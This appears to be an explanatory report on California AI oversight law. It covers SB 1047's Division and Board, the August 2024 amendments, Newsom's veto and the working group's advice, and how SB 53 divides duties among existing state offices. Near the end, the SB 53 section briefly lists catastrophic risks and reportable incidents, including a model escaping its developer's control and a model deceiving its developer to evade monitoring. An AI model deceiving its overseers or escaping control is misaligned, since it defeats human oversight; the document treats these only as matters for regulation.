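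The auditor's report had to assess in detail how the developer was complying, identify any violations, recommend improvements and examine the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor had to sign it. The developer would have included the latest report in its annual certification to the Division, which could have advised the Attorney General about any violations described in the report. A bad report would not have stopped a release by itself, but the bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

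This removed the danger that slow accreditation would block new models, and the Division no longer needed enough experts to judge auditing firms. But it also weakened control over the auditors' quality. Developers could choose their own auditors and might have preferred lenient ones. Auditors still had to follow best practices, so the Division's guidance could have influenced what they did, but the Division could not have disqualified a firm for doing poor work.

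The July amendments also allowed the Division's employees to report violations by the Division to the State Auditor under California's whistleblower law, and required the Division to consider how its own regulations should feature in the model jury instructions it drafted.

The committee's case for the Board was now weaker, because the Division no longer decided who could audit developers. The Division still set the thresholds, which was reason enough for some supervision. The Board kept the same five seats, and the amendments did not add the details Wiener had promised about its responsibilities. Lawmakers did not give the Board a specific power, the approval of regulations and guidance, until August, and by then they had removed the Division.

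## Why was the Division removed in August 2024, and what could the Board still do?

Senator Wiener removed the Division to answer industry complaints, especially from the AI company Anthropic, that a new regulator would tell developers how to make models safe before anyone knew what worked. He announced the amendments on August 15, 2024, the day the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill from its suspense file. The amendments moved the Division's main rulemaking duties to GovOps, sent developers' filings to the Attorney General and dropped most of the Division's other duties. The Board grew from five members to nine. It no longer had a staff to supervise, but GovOps's rules and guidance could not take effect without the Board's approval.

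### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote on July 23 to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) did not support the bill as it stood but promised to do so if lawmakers made all of its proposed changes. It agreed that developers should write and publish safety protocols, and share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. But it did not want the state to decide what a protocol had to contain, or to sue over its contents before any harm had occurred.

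Anthropic based this argument partly on its own experience. Its leaders had spent months writing a similar document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. They concluded that developers needed room to experiment and that state agencies might be wrong about which precautions worked. Anthropic called the agencies' mandate "broad yet vague" and pointed out that the agencies had never built a frontier model. It also warned that the Division might follow a political agenda and hurt startups as well as large developers.

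Anthropic asked lawmakers to delete section 11547.6, which created the Division, and instead give GovOps only the power to raise the threshold for covered models after public comment. GovOps could then have narrowed the law's coverage but not widened it. Developers would have published redacted protocols instead of filing them with the Division. Section 11547.6 also created the Board, which Anthropic's letter did not mention, so the request, taken literally, would have abolished both bodies.

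Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it was one of the few companies the Division would have overseen. Its complaint about prescriptive rules fitted the February text better than the July one, which only required developers to consider the Division's guidance. But the Attorney General could still have cited a departure from that guidance as evidence that a developer's precautions were unreasonable, and under the July text could have sought large penalties without showing that anyone had been hurt.

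### What Wiener accepted

Wiener agreed to remove the Division but not to limit GovOps to raising the threshold. Nathan Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill. He explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that some stakeholders had worried about "excessive institutional overhead." He wrote that GovOps, which already existed, would take over the Division's three most important responsibilities, which were revising the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. Wiener's office said the change would not greatly weaken enforcement because the Attorney General had always been the bill's enforcer.

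Wiener acknowledged that he had not made every change Anthropic wanted but said he had addressed its core concerns (quoted in Crouse, 2024, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*). He had removed the perjury provisions and the uniform pricing rules, and limited most penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. He kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days, and the requirement that cloud companies check their largest customers.

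In a letter to Governor Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) said the amended bill was about halfway between the original bill and its own proposal, and that the benefits now probably outweighed the drawbacks. It was still worried about GovOps, which had gained the power to write binding rules for auditors. Developers did not have to follow GovOps's safety guidance or an auditor's recommendations. But auditors had to judge whether a developer had met all of its safety duties, including the duty to take "reasonable care," and GovOps could influence those judgments. Anthropic did not expect this to lead to unnecessary enforcement, but it found the language ambiguous.

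Moving these powers to GovOps did little to address two of Anthropic's original objections. GovOps had no more experience building frontier models than the Division would have had, and its secretary worked for the Governor, so politics could still have influenced its decisions. The limits on penalties addressed the company's concerns better, because they reduced what the state could do to a developer that had caused no harm.

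Other critics were not satisfied either. CalChamber had objected to the Division's broad scope since the spring, but its coalition also opposed the duties on developers, which largely remained. On August 19, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas that the amendments had made the bill clearer and more flexible, but that its underlying design still had substantial problems.

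### What the Division would have cost

State agencies gave two cost estimates, which covered different things. In May, CDT told the Senate Appropriations Committee that it would need over $7 million in one-time funding and over $9 million in ongoing funding, according to the committee analysis that CalMatters reproduces. The ongoing money would have paid for 24 permanent positions and outside consultants. These figures include CalCompute, so they overstate the cost of the Division alone.

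By August, GovOps was responsible for the Division and the new Board. It told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that the two would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. CDT separately estimated that CalCompute would cost about $7.5 million in the first year and $7.4 million a year after that, including 16 additional positions.

The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. If CDT's plans for CalCompute had not changed since May, subtracting the CalCompute figures from its earlier estimate leaves eight permanent positions and just over $1.6 million a year for the Division. GovOps's lowest figure was three times that amount. The Division had since gained the job of revising the thresholds, and GovOps also had to pay for the Board, but these additions may not explain the whole difference.

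Hiring was likely to be difficult at either price. CDT reported that private companies often paid AI specialists two or three times as much as the state did and could also offer bonuses and shares, so it planned to rely heavily on consultants. The Assembly committee expected GovOps to have the same trouble hiring. It also noted that the General Fund, the state's main account, faced a deficit of tens of billions of dollars over several years.

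This gave the committee a financial reason to want a smaller bill, but Calvin did not mention the state budget in his explanation. The amendments would not have saved the full $5 million to $10 million, since GovOps still had to hire people to write the rules and the Board would have had four more members. The amendments also removed the Division's power to charge fees and the fund that would have held the money. Developers would no longer have paid for their own oversight, and GovOps would have had to compete with other state programs for its budget.

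### Where each duty went

The July 3 text, which built on the June amendments of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, listed twelve duties for the Division. One duty covered two kinds of guidance, so it has two rows below. The last seven rows show powers from elsewhere in the July text. The destinations are those in the final bill, which the Legislature sent to the governor.

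| The Division's duty or power in July | Destination | Result in the final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Review developers' certifications and publish a summary | Deleted | No office had to review or summarize them |
| Advise the Attorney General on possible violations | Deleted | The Attorney General had no designated technical adviser |
| Issue safety guidance | GovOps | New guidance every year, with the Board's approval |
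| Issue guidance on audits | GovOps | Binding regulations, with the Board's approval |
| Publish anonymized incident reports | Deleted | No office had to publish them |
| Issue guidance on AI emergencies | Deleted | None |
| Appoint a committee to advise the Governor on AI emergencies | Deleted | None |
| Appoint a committee on open-source AI | Deleted | The Board kept its open-source member |
| Charge fees | Deleted | Developers paid no fees |
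| Draft model jury instructions | Deleted | The bill listed four factors for judging whether a developer took reasonable care |
| Revise the compute thresholds | GovOps | New regulations every year, with the Board's approval |
| Review existing guidance every two years | GovOps | The annual guidance took its place |
| Publish inflation-adjusted dollar thresholds | Deleted | The amounts still rose with inflation |
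| Receive safety protocols | Public disclosure and Attorney General | Developers published redacted copies; the Attorney General could request full ones |
| Receive audit reports | Public disclosure and Attorney General | The same rules as for protocols |
| Receive certifications of compliance | Attorney General | Developers filed statements without the penalty of perjury |
| Receive incident reports | Attorney General | The 72-hour deadline stayed |
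| Request cloud companies' customer records | Attorney General | The Attorney General already shared this power |
| Choose the format and date of annual certifications | Deleted | None |
| Hold fees in the Programs Fund | Deleted | The bill created no dedicated fund |

The public would have learned more about developers' safety plans than under the July text, which sent the protocols to the Division and promised the public only a summary of the certifications. Companies could redact a protocol or audit report to protect public safety, trade secrets or other confidential information. Auditors could see the full documents, and Calvin expected them to discourage excessive redactions. Developers would have kept the full documents unless the Attorney General asked for them, which addressed much of the business groups' concern about security.

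The bill no longer assigned any office to study what developers filed. The Attorney General could have hired technical experts, and the Department of Justice expected the bill to cost it between several hundred thousand and a few million dollars a year. But the department mainly brings lawsuits, and it might not have examined a routine statement until something went wrong. If someone had stolen a company's model weights, nobody would have had to publish even an anonymous account for other developers to learn from.

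### What the Board could do

The Board would have approved or rejected three things that GovOps had to produce by January 1, 2027, and every year after: regulations setting the compute thresholds, regulations for auditors, and safety guidance. The thresholds had to cover models that posed a "significant" risk of critical harm, rather than the "greatest" risk, as in the July text. This gave GovOps slightly more room to include models. The audit regulations and safety guidance also had to be consistent with guidance from NIST and the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which reduced the chance that California would contradict federal advice.

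The audit rules would have bound auditors directly. The Attorney General could have sought penalties from an auditor who broke them intentionally or recklessly, up to a total of $10 million for related violations. The amendments also moved the first mandatory audits from 2028 to 2026, so auditors could have worked for a year from general best practices before GovOps had to issue its rules.

The bill gave the Board no power to direct GovOps's staff, inspect its files or write rules of its own, so Calvin's statement that the Board would "oversee the work" of GovOps went further than the text. The Board could have withheld approval until GovOps changed a proposal, but it could not have made GovOps propose anything. The bill also set no deadline for the Board's decisions and still had no rule on quorums or voting.

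If the Board had rejected the first threshold regulations, the original figure of 10^26 operations would have stayed in force. If it had rejected the audit rules, auditors would still have had to follow best practices, but they would have had more freedom without binding state standards. If it had rejected GovOps's guidance, developers would have had only federal guidance and industry practice to consider.

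### Nine members and their independence

The Governor would have appointed five of the nine members, subject to Senate confirmation. One had to come from the open-source community and one from the AI industry. The other three had to be an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, an expert in AI safety, and an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics with expertise in AI. The Senate Rules Committee would have appointed the remaining two, who needed no specific qualifications.

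This group was better suited to the job than the five-member Board because it included experts on the dangers the bill was meant to prevent. The new members could have questioned GovOps about whether a threshold matched the evidence on dangerous models. They would also have replaced some of the expertise lost with the Division, although the bill did not make membership a full-time job or give the members a research staff.

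To keep Board members independent, the final bill required them to be free of direct and indirect outside influence and barred them from seeking or taking instructions from anyone. They also could not hold another job that was incompatible with their duties. But the next provision let whoever had appointed a member dismiss that member at any time without giving a reason. Members could serve for up to eight consecutive years, but this did not protect them from dismissal.

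A governor who wanted to keep the compute threshold high could have told the secretary of GovOps not to propose a change, even if GovOps's staff thought the threshold should fall. If a proposal had reached the Board anyway, the governor could not lawfully have told the members to reject it, but could have dismissed those who seemed likely to approve it. The Senate could have refused to confirm their replacements but could not have reinstated the dismissed members.

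A governor who wanted a lower threshold would have had similar advantages. If the Board had decided by simple majority, the Governor's five appointees could have approved GovOps's proposal over the objections of all four legislative appointees. The Board would have been a weak check on a determined governor, who would have controlled both the agency that wrote the rules and most of the people who approved them. It might still have made a bad decision politically harder, because dismissing a respected weapons expert just before a vote would have attracted attention. Fixed terms, with dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, would have protected members much better.

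### Who could have taken the industry seat

The final bill barred Board members from having a financial interest in "an entity that is subject to regulation by the board," when they joined or while they served. This answered the most serious objection to giving industry one of the five seats.

The wording was imprecise because the Board would only have approved regulations issued by GovOps, rather than regulating anyone directly. A court would probably have read the ban as covering developers of covered models and the firms that audited them, since a narrower reading would have made it meaningless. The bill did not define a financial interest or exempt small ones. A member whose retirement fund owned shares in Google's parent company might have needed legal advice before voting.

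The ban would have excluded current employees of the largest AI companies and anyone who owned shares in them. Former employees of private companies could have had trouble qualifying, because they cannot always sell their shares when they leave. The Governor could have chosen the founder of a smaller AI company, an engineer at a firm that used AI without training covered models, or a retired researcher who had sold any shares in the large developers.

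Some of these people would still have had reasons to favor a large developer. A startup founder might have depended on Google for investment or on OpenAI for the model behind the startup's product. The ban might not have applied to that founder, who would not necessarily have owned any part of the larger company. The rules on outside influence and incompatible jobs could have covered the worst cases, but they were vague. The bill also set no waiting period for departing members, so a member could have approved a threshold one month and joined a developer the next.

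### Why halving the threshold might have changed nothing

The $100 million minimum training cost would have limited the Board and GovOps more than the appointment rules would have. From 2027, a newly trained model would still have been covered only if it met both that minimum and a computing threshold, now set by GovOps. The developer would have had to reasonably estimate the cost using average cloud prices at the start of training, even if it owned its computers and had paid less.

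If a company rented a chip for $1.44 an hour and the chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the company would pay $1 for every 10^18 operations. At that rate, training with 10^26 operations would cost $100 million. This is the low end of a 2024 estimate by Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, which expected a model above the threshold to cost $100 million or more, according to a Senate analysis in the CalMatters collection.

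Suppose GovOps halves the threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations and the Board approves. The table shows how this would affect three invented models, ignoring inflation.

| Model | Operations used in training | Cost | Covered at 10^26? | Covered at 5 × 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 10^25 | $40 million | No | No |
| B | 8 × 10^25 | $80 million | No | No |
| C | 1.5 × 10^26 | $150 million | Yes | Yes |

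Model B, the kind of model the change is supposed to cover, now passes the computing test but still fails the cost test. The same is true of every other model between the old and new thresholds, so GovOps has halved the threshold without bringing any more models under the law.

Which models the law covers depends on the price of computing. If T is GovOps's threshold and p is the price of one operation, the law covers a model only when its training uses more operations than both T and $100 million ÷ p. At $2 per 10^18 operations, $100 million buys 5 × 10^25 operations. Model B costs $160 million to train at that price, so halving the threshold brings it under the law. At 50 cents, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26 operations. Model C then costs only $75 million and is no longer covered, even if GovOps leaves the threshold unchanged.

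GovOps could have extended the law to smaller models only while computing was expensive enough for those models to meet the dollar minimum, unless the Legislature lowered it. This would probably have become harder each year, because computing has tended to get cheaper and inflation adjustments would have raised the minimum. GovOps could always have narrowed the law by setting a high enough computing threshold, which was the one power Anthropic had wanted it to have.

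GovOps would have had more freedom over fine-tuning, where the minimum cost was $10 million. At the assumed price of $1 per 10^18 operations, the original fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations corresponds to $30 million. Halving it would have extended coverage to companies that spent between $15 million and $30 million fine-tuning a covered model. Lowering it below 10^25 operations would have had no further effect, because companies that spent less than $10 million would still have been exempt.

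## Did the veto reject the idea of a new state body?

Governor Newsom's veto stopped California from creating the Board, but he stated no objection to the Board itself. In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Newsom (2024) mentioned it once, while summarizing the bill, as "a state entity" that would oversee the development of large AI models. He objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate and to how little evidence supported that choice. He then asked a group of academics for advice. In their final report, published in June 2025, they recommended more disclosure and a system for reporting AI incidents, but left open whether a new office or an existing one should do the work.

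### What Newsom objected to

Newsom criticized SB 1047 for covering only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security." This was a fair criticism, and the Board could not have fixed the problem, because a dangerous model that cost $5 million to train would still have fallen below the bill's minimum training cost.

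He also complained that the bill ignored whether an AI system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it held large models to strict standards even for basic tasks. This objection is weaker for a bill about catastrophes. A model that sorts a company's email may also be able to help someone make a biological weapon, so its developer has to keep it secure however customers use it. The objection makes more sense for everyday harms such as biased hiring decisions, which SB 1047 did not try to prevent.

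Newsom's broadest complaint was that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." He did not explain the phrase, but he seems to have wanted evidence of how quickly models were improving and what dangers would follow. He added that regulation had to keep pace with the technology. SB 1047 partly addressed this with annual updates to the compute thresholds and safety guidance, which Newsom did not discuss. He could have replied that the updates were too narrow, since GovOps could change the number of operations in the thresholds but could not replace computing power with a better measure of risk.

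Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that developers had to adopt safety protocols and that penalties had to be enforceable. He disagreed with people who thought the state had no role in regulating AI's national security risks. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted," especially if Congress did nothing.

As examples of evidence-based work, Newsom cited the U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidance on national security risks and state agencies' studies of how AI could threaten California's critical infrastructure. These examples don't show that he preferred existing agencies to a new one, because he presented the work as information for policymakers, and neither the guidance nor the studies were a substitute for the Board. He promised to keep working on both legislation and regulation but didn't say who should regulate.

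### What his motives might have been

The veto message shows only the reasons Newsom was willing to give in public. A governor does not have to list every objection to a bill, so the fact that he did not mention the Board does not prove that he would have accepted it in another bill.

Newsom's other vetoes that month offer some evidence. According to the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), he rejected SB 1463, which would have required him to appoint a director for a disability services program, because an existing official already ran the program. He rejected SB 983, which would have created a task force on alternative fuels, partly because of its cost and its overlap with existing law. He also vetoed SB 892, which would have required the California Department of Technology to write a standard for the automated decision systems that the state buys, objecting that it would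 disrupt work already under way and add unbudgeted costs.

Newsom was therefore willing to criticize a bill for creating an unnecessary post or spending money the state had not set aside. He made neither complaint about SB 1047, although it would have created the Board without funding it, so the Board is less likely to have been one of his main reasons for the veto. This evidence is modest, because SB 1047 had attracted national attention and he may have left administrative complaints out of such a prominent message.

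Newsom's dealings with the Legislature do not settle whether he opposed a new state body. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* noted that he generally took no position on bills before they reached him. If he had asked Wiener for amendments, his requests might have shown whether he wanted to keep the Board. He later signed SB 53, which had no dedicated body, but lawmakers did not offer him a version with one.

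The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which had proposed the Board in June 2024, did not interpret the veto as a rejection of it. In a later analysis of SB 53, the committee described the Board as a new state agency, but wrote that Newsom had emphasized the "evidence dilemma," the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late to prevent harm. Newsom had not used the term, but it fits his argument.

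### Did the bill's opponents object to the Board?

OpenAI made the clearest objection to the Board in a letter to Wiener on August 21, with a copy to Newsom. OpenAI (2024) complained that the bill gave the Attorney General and the Board responsibility for risks such as biological and nuclear weapons, which it thought federal agencies should handle. It also warned that states would compete with the federal government for a small number of experts, leaving every agency weaker. The point about experts was reasonable, since both CDT and GovOps expected trouble hiring them. But Newsom rejected the argument that California should leave national security risks to Washington, so his message gives little reason to think OpenAI persuaded him to oppose the Board.

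Eight business and policy groups, including NetChoice (2024), objected to GovOps's powers in a joint letter asking for a veto. They complained that GovOps could revise the definition of a covered model, and that the definition depended on average cloud-computing prices, which were hard to establish because large customers negotiate their own terms. They concluded that developers would be at the mercy of "regulatory whim." But they mixed up GovOps's power to revise the definition with the problem of estimating an average price. Estimating one could have been difficult, but developers would have had to do it even if GovOps had never revised the definition.

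SIIA (2024) and the Consumer Technology Association also requested a veto without naming the Board. They preferred to rely on the U.S. AI Safety Institute, partly because California's budget was limited. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), which also did not mention the Board, called the bill premature and said it duplicated federal work.

CalChamber had attacked the Division in the spring, but when its coalition urged Assembly members to vote against the bill in August, it did not object to the Board. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) argued that equating a model's size with its risk made the bill both too broad and too narrow, and Newsom made a similar argument a month later. Google and Mozilla also opposed the bill, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, said he supported AI regulation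 but feared that developers of open-source models would be liable for what other people did with them.

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill on August 15, the day the Assembly Appropriations Committee removed the Division. According to Roll Call and Government Technology, their main arguments were that methods for measuring AI risk were still immature, that the bill prioritized hypothetical disasters over existing problems such as deepfakes, and that it would hurt open-source development and California's economy. None of these arguments concerned the Division or the Board.

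The group's leader, Representative Zoe Lofgren, had written to Wiener on August 7, when the bill still contained both bodies, but her letter mentioned neither (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She asked lawmakers to put the bill aside for further study, though she supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections.

Lofgren and Representative Anna Eshoo came closer to the subject in their August 19 letter to the Assembly Speaker. According to House Science Committee Democrats, they warned that if only a few large companies had to comply with the law, those companies could influence regulators to protect their own power. This argument about regulatory capture would have applied well to the Board's industry seat, but they did not apply it there. They mainly wanted California to defer to Congress.

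The bill's supporters did not campaign for a new regulator either. The 2024 *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, sent to Newsom and legislative leaders, called SB 1047 the bare minimum for effective regulation and reassured them that it required no license. By the time Newsom decided, both sides were arguing mostly about developers' duties and liability.

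### How Wiener and the sponsors responded

Wiener called the veto a setback for public oversight of powerful companies. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint release by the bill's sponsors (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action), he accused Newsom of saying that the bill went both too far and not far enough. He called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd," because leading AI researchers had helped write it. He also said he would have welcomed the criticism while he could still amend the bill.

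The first complaint is not entirely fair. Newsom's position was roughly that the bill covered too few models and imposed unnecessary duties on the ones it did cover, and a law can do both. Wiener's complaint about timing was stronger, because lawmakers could have changed the criteria for covered models if Newsom had raised the problem earlier.

Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the veto on the technology industry's influence. Newsom accepted the industry's argument about model size but rejected its arguments that the dangers were only theoretical and that states should stay out of the matter. Lobbying may have changed his mind about model size, or he may have reached that view independently. Neither Wiener nor any of the three sponsors mentioned losing the Board.

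### What the working group recommended

In September 2024, Newsom asked three experts to advise him on regulating AI: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, but two of its best-known supporters, Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, reviewed the group's draft in March 2025. The group received more than 60 comments on the draft, and the Office of the Governor of California (2025) released the final version on June 17.

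The group took no position on any particular bill, but it accepted more kinds of evidence than many of SB 1047's critics did. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that lawmakers should use simulations, tests and lessons from other industries, as well as harms that had already happened. They pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause great damage. They also found that, since the veto, evidence had grown that AI could help novices trying to make weapons. In one study, for example, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. This supported Wiener's view that the state could act before a disaster, although it did not show that SB 1047 was the right way to do so.

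The group wanted developers to publish more about their training data, safety and security practices, tests before release and their models' effects on society. It cited a 2024 index in which 14 major developers scored an average of 31 percent for openness about how they reduced risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects. Bommasani and colleagues generally preferred public disclosure to private filings because outsiders such as journalists and academics often notice harms first, and governments have limited resources. This approach needs fewer state employees than the Division's review of certifications would have, but it depends on outsiders having the time and skill to check what companies publish.

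The group therefore also called for independent assessment. AI companies' terms of service can prohibit safety research, and researchers who break them risk losing access to the models or being sued. Bommasani and colleagues supported a safe harbor, a legal protection for researchers who test models in the public interest. They valued assessors with no commercial ties to the developer. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an auditor, who would have had more access to internal documents but less independence.

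The group found that many whistleblower laws protect only employees who report illegal conduct. A company that releases a model in violation of its own safety policy may not have broken any law, so an employee who reports it may have no protection. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that lawmakers consider protecting reports of a wider range of dangerous conduct. They also raised the possibility of protecting contractors, but noted that this would cost developers more.

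For incidents, they recommended a government-run system with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users. It would start with a short, precise list of harms to limit trivial reports, and officials would revise the list as they learn more. Officials would also share reports with agencies that know the field. For example, a report about a medical AI system could go to a health regulator.

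The group partly agreed with Newsom about thresholds. It thought computing power could be an easy way to identify models that needed more attention, but should not be the only test. It also thought lawmakers needed a way to change the threshold or replace computing power as the measure. Bommasani and colleagues pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which lets a regulator consider other factors, such as a model's abilities and number of users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to dangerous models that the compute threshold misses. This panel was the closest thing in the report to the Board, but the group did not propose one for California.

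### What the report said about institutions

The table shows who would have done the work under each recommendation.

| Subject | Who would act | Which institution the group suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers publish information and outsiders examine it | None in particular; some information could go to an agency or a certified auditor |
| Outside assessment | Independent researchers test models | States could use federal AI institutions' expertise |
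| Whistleblowing | Employees, and possibly contractors, report dangers | A company's board or a government office could receive reports |
| Incident reporting | Developers must report and users may report | A government system, with no agency named |
| Thresholds | Policymakers revise the numbers and measures | None |

Bommasani and colleagues came closest to an opinion on new bodies when they discussed the cost of incident reporting. They wrote that agencies could add the system to their existing work, which would reduce the need for "new institutional structures." This was advice about saving money on one program, and they did not rule out a new office for incident reports or address whether California needed a dedicated body for other tasks, such as revising thresholds.

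They also thought that agencies could use existing legal powers against some of the risks that incident reports revealed, and that a review of those powers might find gaps. This leaves the choice of institution open, because the Legislature can fill a gap by giving new powers to an existing agency, or create a new office to coordinate the powers that agencies already have.

The group was clearer that whoever did the work would need enough staff. It warned that investigating reports could be expensive and cited an estimate that the federal government's mandatory reporting system for cyber incidents would cost billions of dollars over ten years. California's system would presumably be much smaller, but the group did not estimate its cost or assess whether any state office had the necessary expertise.

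Several people who commented on the draft had raised this problem. They doubted that California's government knew enough about AI to regulate it, and a few thought meaningful oversight might be impossible. Bommasani and colleagues summarized these concerns but said they were outside the report's scope. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as an attempt to put the group's recommendations into law, so lawmakers had to decide for themselves which offices would receive the reports and who would read them.

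## Which existing bodies does SB 53 use, and for what?

SB 53 divides oversight of frontier AI among four existing state offices and creates no dedicated body. Cal OES receives reports of dangerous incidents, CDT recommends changes to the law's definitions, the Attorney General receives whistleblower reports and sues developers, and GovOps hosts a temporary group to plan CalCompute if lawmakers fund it. California became the first state with a law specifically about frontier model safety when Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

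The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the largest developers to write and publish their own safety standards, and lets the Attorney General seek penalties from a developer that does not follow them. None of the four offices sets safety standards for developers.

### Which companies have to comply

SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer," anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the developer's later training of the same model, so a company that uses 9 × 10^25 operations initially and 2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning is over the threshold. Unlike SB 1047, the law has no minimum training cost, so a model cannot fall out of its scope because computing gets cheaper. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

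Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments and publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and uses outside assessors. It must follow this framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification.

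A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight;
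- escape the control of its developer or user.

### What Cal OES receives

Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to Cal OES. The law defines four kinds, most of which became narrower during 2025. The last column below shows the July version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described in its analysis *SB 53* (2025).

| Event | Extra condition in the signed law | Extra condition in July 2025 |
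|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals model weights without permission | Death or bodily injury results | None |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Harm results | Harm results |
| A developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results | Death, injury or financial damage results |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | The deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | None |

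The change to the first kind of incident matters most. Under SB 1047, Larkspur, the invented company whose contractor stole its model weights, would have had 72 hours to report the theft. Under SB 53, it has to report the theft only if it leads to a death or an injury, and by then it may be too late to warn anyone. Deception by a model is now the only incident a developer has to report before harm occurs.

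A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority could be the police or another public safety agency, and does not have to be Cal OES.

The report must give the date of the event, explain why it qualifies, describe it in "a short and plain statement" and say whether it involved internal use of a model. Cal OES must review every report from a developer and may review those from the public. But the law gives the office no power to demand documents, question employees or inspect a company, so it may have only the developer's account.

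Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This fills a gap in public reporting, because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, if it releases it at all. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies Cal OES in writing of another reasonable schedule.

The incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from California's Public Records Act. Cal OES must let only staff who need the reports on internal use see them. It may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to security and trade secrets. From January 1, 2027, it must also send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report that combines information about incidents without naming the companies.

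Cal OES may make regulations only to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's incident-reporting rules. The federal requirements must be at least substantially equivalent to California's and be intended to address catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal version. If it breaks those requirements, it violates SB 53, even if the federal document is only voluntary guidance.

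Letting developers comply by following a federal reporting rule would spare them from reporting the same event twice, but it could leave Cal OES with less information. The federal rule does not have to require reports to California, so a developer could comply by reporting only to the federal government. Cal OES would then have fewer incidents to describe in its yearly report.

### What CDT can recommend

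By January 1, 2027, and every year after, CDT must recommend whether the Legislature should change the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." CDT cannot change them itself, so if it finds the threshold of 10^26 operations too high, the threshold stays the same until lawmakers pass another bill and the governor signs it. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it urgent.

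SB 1047 would have let GovOps change only the number of operations, but CDT can also question the revenue threshold or suggest replacing computing power with another measure. In its September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested that new definitions could depend on what models can do.

Some of the law's criteria make this harder. CDT has to aim for simple definitions that outsiders can verify and that let a company determine before training whether the law will apply to it. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon would measure the danger more directly than counting operations, but nobody can run that test until training is at least partly finished. CDT also has to consult academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies, and align its recommendations with any federal definition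 that fits the law's purposes.

### What the Attorney General can do

The Attorney General receives reports from employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The law protects these employees from retaliation if they reasonably believe that their employer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. They can use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, or report to a federal authority or certain people within the company.

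The whistleblower rules reach slightly further than the rest of the law, covering dangers from a frontier developer's smaller models and counting the theft of model weights as an incident if it causes property damage. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that their report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A large frontier developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. From 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymized yearly report on what employees have disclosed.

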